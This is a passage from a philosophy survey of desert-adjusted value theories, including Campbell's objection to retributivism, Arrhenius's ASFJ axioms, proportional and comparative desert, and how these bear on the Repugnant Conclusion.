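| D | suffers slightly less than he deserves | suffers exactly what he deserves |
| E | suffers slightly less than he deserves | does not exist |

B is better than E, since they differ only in Stalin's suffering. Campbell stipulates that the change in Hitler's suffering matters more than the change in Stalin's, so D is better than C. The proposal implies that B is incommensurate with C, and D with E, because the outcomes in each pair differ only in whether Hitler exists.

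If D were worse than B, then C, which is worse than D, would also be worse than B. If D were better than B or equally good, it would be better than E. Both results contradict the proposal, so D and B must be incommensurate. Yet D differs from B in only two ways. Stalin gets less of what he deserves, which is bad, and Hitler has been added, which is supposedly neutral. D should therefore be worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because combining a neutral change with a bad one can result in an outcome that is not worse overall.

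One could reply that the value of a whole need not match the values of its parts. Campbell's example is a parent who watches a child's first steps without emotion. The steps are good and the lack of emotion may be neutral in itself, but the combination may not be good. Campbell accepts that there may be such cases but thinks they need an explanation, which in this case is that joy would be the fitting response. He sees no comparable explanation for why adding Hitler should cancel out the loss in Stalin's case.

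Retributivists might instead say that if Hitler exists, it is better that he suffer what he deserves, but that this gives us no reason to want him to exist. This view is natural and seems to fit what Arrhenius says about retributivists, but it leads to a contradiction when applied to the same table. D and E should be equally good, because they differ only in whether Hitler exists. C should be better than E, because Stalin gets what he deserves and adding Hitler is neutral. But D is better than C, so D must also be better than E, which contradicts the claim that they are equally good.

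One could avoid the contradiction by denying that "better than" is transitive. This is a serious drawback, especially for consequentialists. If x is better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, then whichever we choose, a better option is available.

Campbell shows in an appendix that the paradox arises even if evil people deserve a bad period rather than a bad life. In his example, Hitler's life is good for him overall, and only one long stretch of it contains the suffering he deserves. This matters for justicism because it starts from episodes of pleasure and pain.

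Campbell concludes that it would be reasonable to reject axiological retributivism. No published reply to his paper seems to have appeared. He also describes a fallback for people who still want desert to count, on which getting exactly what one deserves is neutral and getting more or less is bad. The neutral range then shrinks to a single level. Hitler's existence in A++ is neutral, his existence in A+ is bad, and A++ is still better than A+. This view gives up the claim that deserved suffering is good. It also seems to imply, if we extend it to everyone, that nearly every birth makes the world worse with respect to desert, since hardly anyone gets exactly what they deserve.

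Within justicism, the fallback would give a life at (−10, −10) a desert value of zero and an intrinsic value of −10. Creating wicked people and punishing them would then make the world worse, as Arrhenius thinks it should. Punishing a wicked person could still be better than letting them escape all pain, provided that escaping would give their life a desert value below −10. But the fallback does not help with the mildly happy people who deserve 100. Their lives could still be worth −49 each, and adding ten tortured people would still be better than adding 101 mildly happy ones.

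## Arrhenius's axioms for desert, tested on sharing a fixed amount of welfare

Feldman designed justicism to answer the objection from justice, so it should at least divide a fixed amount of welfare fairly. Carlson showed in *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert* that it doesn't always. Suppose two people deserve 100 units each and there are only 100 units to share. If one person gets everything, the total value is 200 − 50 = 150. If each gets 50, the total is about 120 on Carlson's reading of Feldman's graph, so justicism ranks giving everything to one person higher. On Vallentyne's reading, the equal split is also worth 150, so justicism ranks the two distributions equally, which is hardly better.

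Belardinelli traces the problem to having the value of a life rise linearly with welfare. Moving a unit of welfare from one person to another then adds exactly as much value to one life as it takes from the other. The same thing happens under Feldman's original principles when desert is neutral, because the value of a life then equals its welfare. One person with 100 units of pleasure and another with 100 units of pain have a total value of zero, the same as two people with neither, even though all four deserve nothing.

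Carlson proposes two conditions for any theory that is supposed to answer the objection from justice, and Feldman's theory violates both:

- Exact desert: if the available welfare equals the total that people deserve, the best distribution gives each person exactly what they deserve.
- Equal shares: if everyone has the same desert level, an equal distribution of a given amount of welfare is better than any other.

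He also suggests a formula to replace Feldman's graph:

IV(p, d) = d + (p − d)ᵏ if p ≥ d, where k is between 0 and 1

IV(p, d) = d − (d − p)ᵐ if p < d, where m is greater than 1

With m = 2, the equal split in the example is worth −4,800 and the unequal one −9,800. But the formula doesn't always favor the equal split when gaps are small. If two people deserve ten units each, giving them 11 and 9 comes out as good as giving them 10 and 10, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. With gaps of less than one unit, an unequal split can be better. Carlson acknowledges this in a note. He assumes that all amounts are whole numbers and suggests treating a gap of 1 as 1.1.

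### The axioms

Arrhenius does not offer a formula. He sets out conditions that desert value should satisfy and proves what follows from them. His theory, Additively Separable Fit Justicism (ASFJ), has four parts:

1. The intrinsic value of a life is its welfare plus its desert value: IV(p, d) = p + DV(p, d).
2. The value of a population is the sum of the intrinsic values of the lives in it.
3. For a given desert level, desert value is higher the smaller the distance between p and d, and equal distances give equal desert value.
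4. For a given desert level, when a fixed change in welfare improves the fit, it adds more desert value the worse the fit was before.

Under the third axiom, one unit too many and one unit too few are equally bad fits. This is compatible with the intuition that getting more than one deserves is better than getting less, because welfare also counts, so (4, 3) has a higher intrinsic value than (2, 3). Arrhenius also describes a variant in which desert value stays constant above the desert level. It is for people who think that justice is fully satisfied once everyone has at least what they deserve, as one might if desert depends on need.

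Many functions satisfy the axioms. A simple one, not Arrhenius's own, is DV(p, d) = −(p − d)². For a person who deserves 10 units, going from 3 units to 4 raises desert value from −49 to −36, a gain of 13. Going from 4 to 5 raises it by only 11.

Suppose now that there are six units to share between two people who deserve ten each.

| Shares | Welfare | Desert value | Intrinsic value |
|---|---|---|---|
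| 6 and 0 | 6 | −16 − 100 = −116 | −110 |
| 5 and 1 | 6 | −25 − 81 = −106 | −100 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | −49 − 49 = −98 | −92 |

The equal split is best, and Arrhenius proves that this holds for every function that satisfies the axioms. Total welfare is the same however we divide the six units, so only desert value matters. Start with one person at 3 units and the other at 0, and ask who should get the remaining three. Either way the fit improves, but the person at 0 is further from what they deserve, so by the fourth axiom the gain is greater if they get the units:

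DV(3, 10) − DV(0, 10) > DV(6, 10) − DV(3, 10)

Rearranging this shows that two lives at (3, 10) have more desert value than one at (6, 10) and one at (0, 10) together. The argument is similar if both people have more than they deserve. If the desert level is near the midpoint between the two unequal shares, the third axiom is enough, because the equal share is then at least as close to the desert level as either unequal share, and closer than one of them.

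For larger groups, Arrhenius equalizes people in pairs. Four people with 10, 8, 6 and 4 units become 9, 9, 5 and 5, and then all have 7. But pairing doesn't always make everyone equal. Three people with 6, 0 and 0 units can get ever closer to 2 each, but they never reach it in a finite number of steps. The proof is easy to repair by adding a fourth person who already has 2 units. The pairs then go from 6, 0, 0 and 2 to 3, 3, 1 and 1, and then to 2 each. The fourth person starts and ends with the same amount, so the improvement must come from the other three.

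Carlson's exact-desert condition follows from the third axiom alone. Each life's desert value is highest when p = d, so if the total allows everyone to get exactly what they deserve, that distribution is best. If two people deserve 8 and 4 units and there are 12 to share, they should therefore get 8 and 4. In the squared example, this division has a desert value of 0, compared with −8 for giving them 6 each.

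### People who deserve different amounts

The third and fourth axioms compare only lives with the same desert level, so they do not determine how to divide six units of welfare between two people who deserve 8 and 4. The obvious remedy is to extend the axioms to all lives, so that only the size of the gap between welfare and desert matters. The best division would then be 5 and 1, which leaves each person three units short.

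Arrhenius rejects this extension because it treats (1, 2) and (99, 100) alike. Each person is one unit short of what they deserve, so on this extension giving a unit to either would add the same value. But it seems fairer to help the first, who has only half of what they deserve, than the second, who has almost all of it. Similarly, dividing the six units into 4 and 2 seems better than dividing them into 5 and 1, because 4 and 2 gives each person half of what they deserve.

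Arrhenius calls one problem, about virtue, "quite shattering". If only the gap between welfare and desert matters, (10, 10) has more desert value than (10, 20), and because welfare is the same in both, it also has more intrinsic value. We could then improve the world by making a person less virtuous, or by making less of an effort ourselves. Carlson's formula has the same consequence, since it gives (10, 10) a value of 10 and (10, 20) a value of 20 − 10ᵐ, which is below 10 for every permitted m (−80 if m = 2).

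The objection is weaker if desert depends on need because, as Belardinelli notes, a life with fewer needs, all of them met, may well be better. But the objection also applies to Feldman, who assigns 2 to (1, 1) and −49 to (1, 100). ASFJ avoids it only by not comparing the two lives, and a complete theory would have to compare them.

Could the theory measure fit by proportions instead? On this view, an additional unit should go to whoever has the smallest fraction of what they deserve. This requires a scale on which one person can deserve twice as much as another. Even with such a scale, the rule gives strange results:

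- Between (1, 100) and (0, 1), the unit goes to the second person, who has none of what they deserve. The first has a hundredth of it but is 99 units short.
- Between (−100, 0) and (−1, 0), the rule gives no answer, because it requires dividing by zero.
- Suppose we divide four units in proportion to desert between people who deserve −5 and 1. The shares are −5/−4 and 1/−4 of the total, so the person who deserves to suffer gets 5 units and the other gets −1.

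Belardinelli's solution is to measure welfare and desert on a scale with only positive numbers, where bad lives and wicked people score below some threshold but above zero. She leaves open how to construct the scale, which is a serious gap because the position of zero determines which shares are proportional.

She also observes that the desert-value curve can have different shapes at different desert levels, so Arrhenius's weaker axioms can be combined with proportional shares. One function that does this for people with positive desert is DV(p, d) = d − (p − d)²/d. It divides the six units into 4 and 2, and it gives a higher value to (10, 20) than to (10, 10). It also matches Feldman's values of 200 for (100, 100) and 2 for (1, 1). But it is undefined for people who deserve nothing, so it doesn't solve the problem at zero. Arrhenius offers no compromise either, and regards ASFJ as a default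 theory for others to build on.

### Comparative desert

ASFJ looks at each life separately. So does the graph in Kagan's *The Geometry of Desert* (2005), but Kagan intends it to show only noncomparative desert, which concerns what a person gets relative to what that person deserves. He and Hurka think that we also need principles about how people fare compared with one another. Arrhenius replies that ASFJ already favors equal shares for equally deserving people. In Hurka's counterexample, two equally deserving people both have less than they deserve, but one is better off. Hurka thinks that reducing the better-off person to the other's level would be an improvement in one respect. Arrhenius is inclined to grant this, but the outcome would be worse overall because welfare would fall and would fit desert less well, and a value that never affects the overall ranking is superfluous. *Explaining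 the Geometry of Desert* argues against Hurka with a case of two equally deserving saints on separate islands, one with 8 units of welfare and the other with 4. The first loses part of his hand and falls to 4. If comparative desert mattered, this loss would be less bad than the same loss would have been if the other saint had never existed, which is hard to believe.

Hurka's second case is harder for Arrhenius. Both people have more than they deserve, and we can raise the worse-off one to the other's level. This increases welfare but makes it fit desert less well, so comparative desert could determine whether the change is an improvement. Arrhenius therefore proposes a further condition, that more welfare always makes a life more valuable. People who accept this condition don't need comparative desert. Retributivists will reject it. In an example of Kagan's, a man causes an explosion to injure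 a coworker and is hurt himself, and retributivists may think it better to leave him in pain even if there is enough painkiller for both. But Arrhenius doubts that comparative desert will appeal to retributivists either. If one criminal has escaped to the Caribbean while another is serving a slightly too lenient sentence, comparative desert gives us a reason to free the prisoner and send him to the Caribbean with a million dollars, which retributivists should find absurd. A retributivist could avoid this implication, though, by applying comparative desert only to people who deserve something good.

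### Populations of different sizes

Arrhenius hoped that accounting for desert would let us avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without changing how we add up welfare, for example by using averages. His axioms cannot do this. He doesn't discuss the point, but it follows because the third and fourth axioms only constrain differences in desert value between lives with the same desert level. If we add a constant to the desert value of every life, these differences stay the same, so the axioms still hold. The ranking of populations of equal size also stays the same, because each total rises by the same amount. But a larger population's total rises more than a smaller one's.

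In the squared example, a life at (1, 100) is worth 1 − 99² = −9,800, so no number of such lives could be better than a happy population. If we add 10,000 to the value of every life, the same life is worth 200 and a life at (100, 100) is worth 10,100, so 51 people with one unit of welfare each outweigh one person with a hundred. Both versions satisfy every axiom and agree on how to share any amount of welfare among a fixed group of people, but the first avoids the Repugnant Conclusion for people who deserve 100 and the second implies it. To choose between them, we must decide how good a life is compared with no life at all, and principles about sharing welfare can't determine that.

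If everyone deserves 100, no choice of constant avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and a violation of the Non-Sadism Condition, and no change to Feldman's numbers did either. Without the constant, ten tortured people at (−100, 100) are worth −401,000 in the squared example, and 41 people at (1, 100) are worth −401,800, so adding the tortured people would be better than adding the 41. A constant of 9,800 would make a life at (1, 100) worth zero, but a life with slightly more welfare would have positive value and one with slightly less would have negative value.

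Arrhenius's other commitments make it difficult to give barely good lives negative value. If a world can't be better merely because people are less virtuous, (1, 100) must be at least as good as (1, 1). A person at (1, 1), who deserves one unit and gets it, presumably has a life of positive value, so (1, 100) must have positive value as well. The Repugnant Conclusion then follows for people who deserve 100.

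Feldman's value of −49 for (1, 100) also conflicts with the condition that more welfare always makes a life more valuable. By the third axiom, (199, 100) is as bad a fit as (1, 100), so on his numbers it has a desert value of −50 and an intrinsic value of 149. But (100, 100) has an intrinsic value of 200, so adding 99 units of welfare would make the life less valuable.

A newer proposal gives barely good lives positive value. Kershnar and Tooley (2022), in *The Mathematics of Desert*, test principles by asking whom God would prefer to create. They conclude that a more deserving person's life is always more valuable than a less deserving person's life with the same welfare, and that a life with positive desert and positive welfare never makes the world worse. In Arrhenius's notation, their first equation is IV(p, d) = p + d − |p − d|/2. It gives (1, 100) a value of 51.5, so if we add up the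 values of lives, four such lives have more total value than one life at (100, 100). The equation also fails Carlson's older test, because if two people deserve ten units each, shares of 5 and 1 have the same total value as shares of 3 and 3, namely 19.

Avoiding this problem seems to require doing more than simply adding up the value of each life. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* accepts Feldman's answer for people who deserve far more than they get. For creatures who deserve and receive very little, it proposes that each additional life contributes less of its value to the world than the one before, so the total never passes some finite limit. Ten billion excellent lives could then be better than any number of barely good ones. But the proposal does not explain how to weight a population in which some lives are good and others are bad. If the same discount applied to suffering, once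 enough people were being tortured, torturing a million more would make the world almost no worse.
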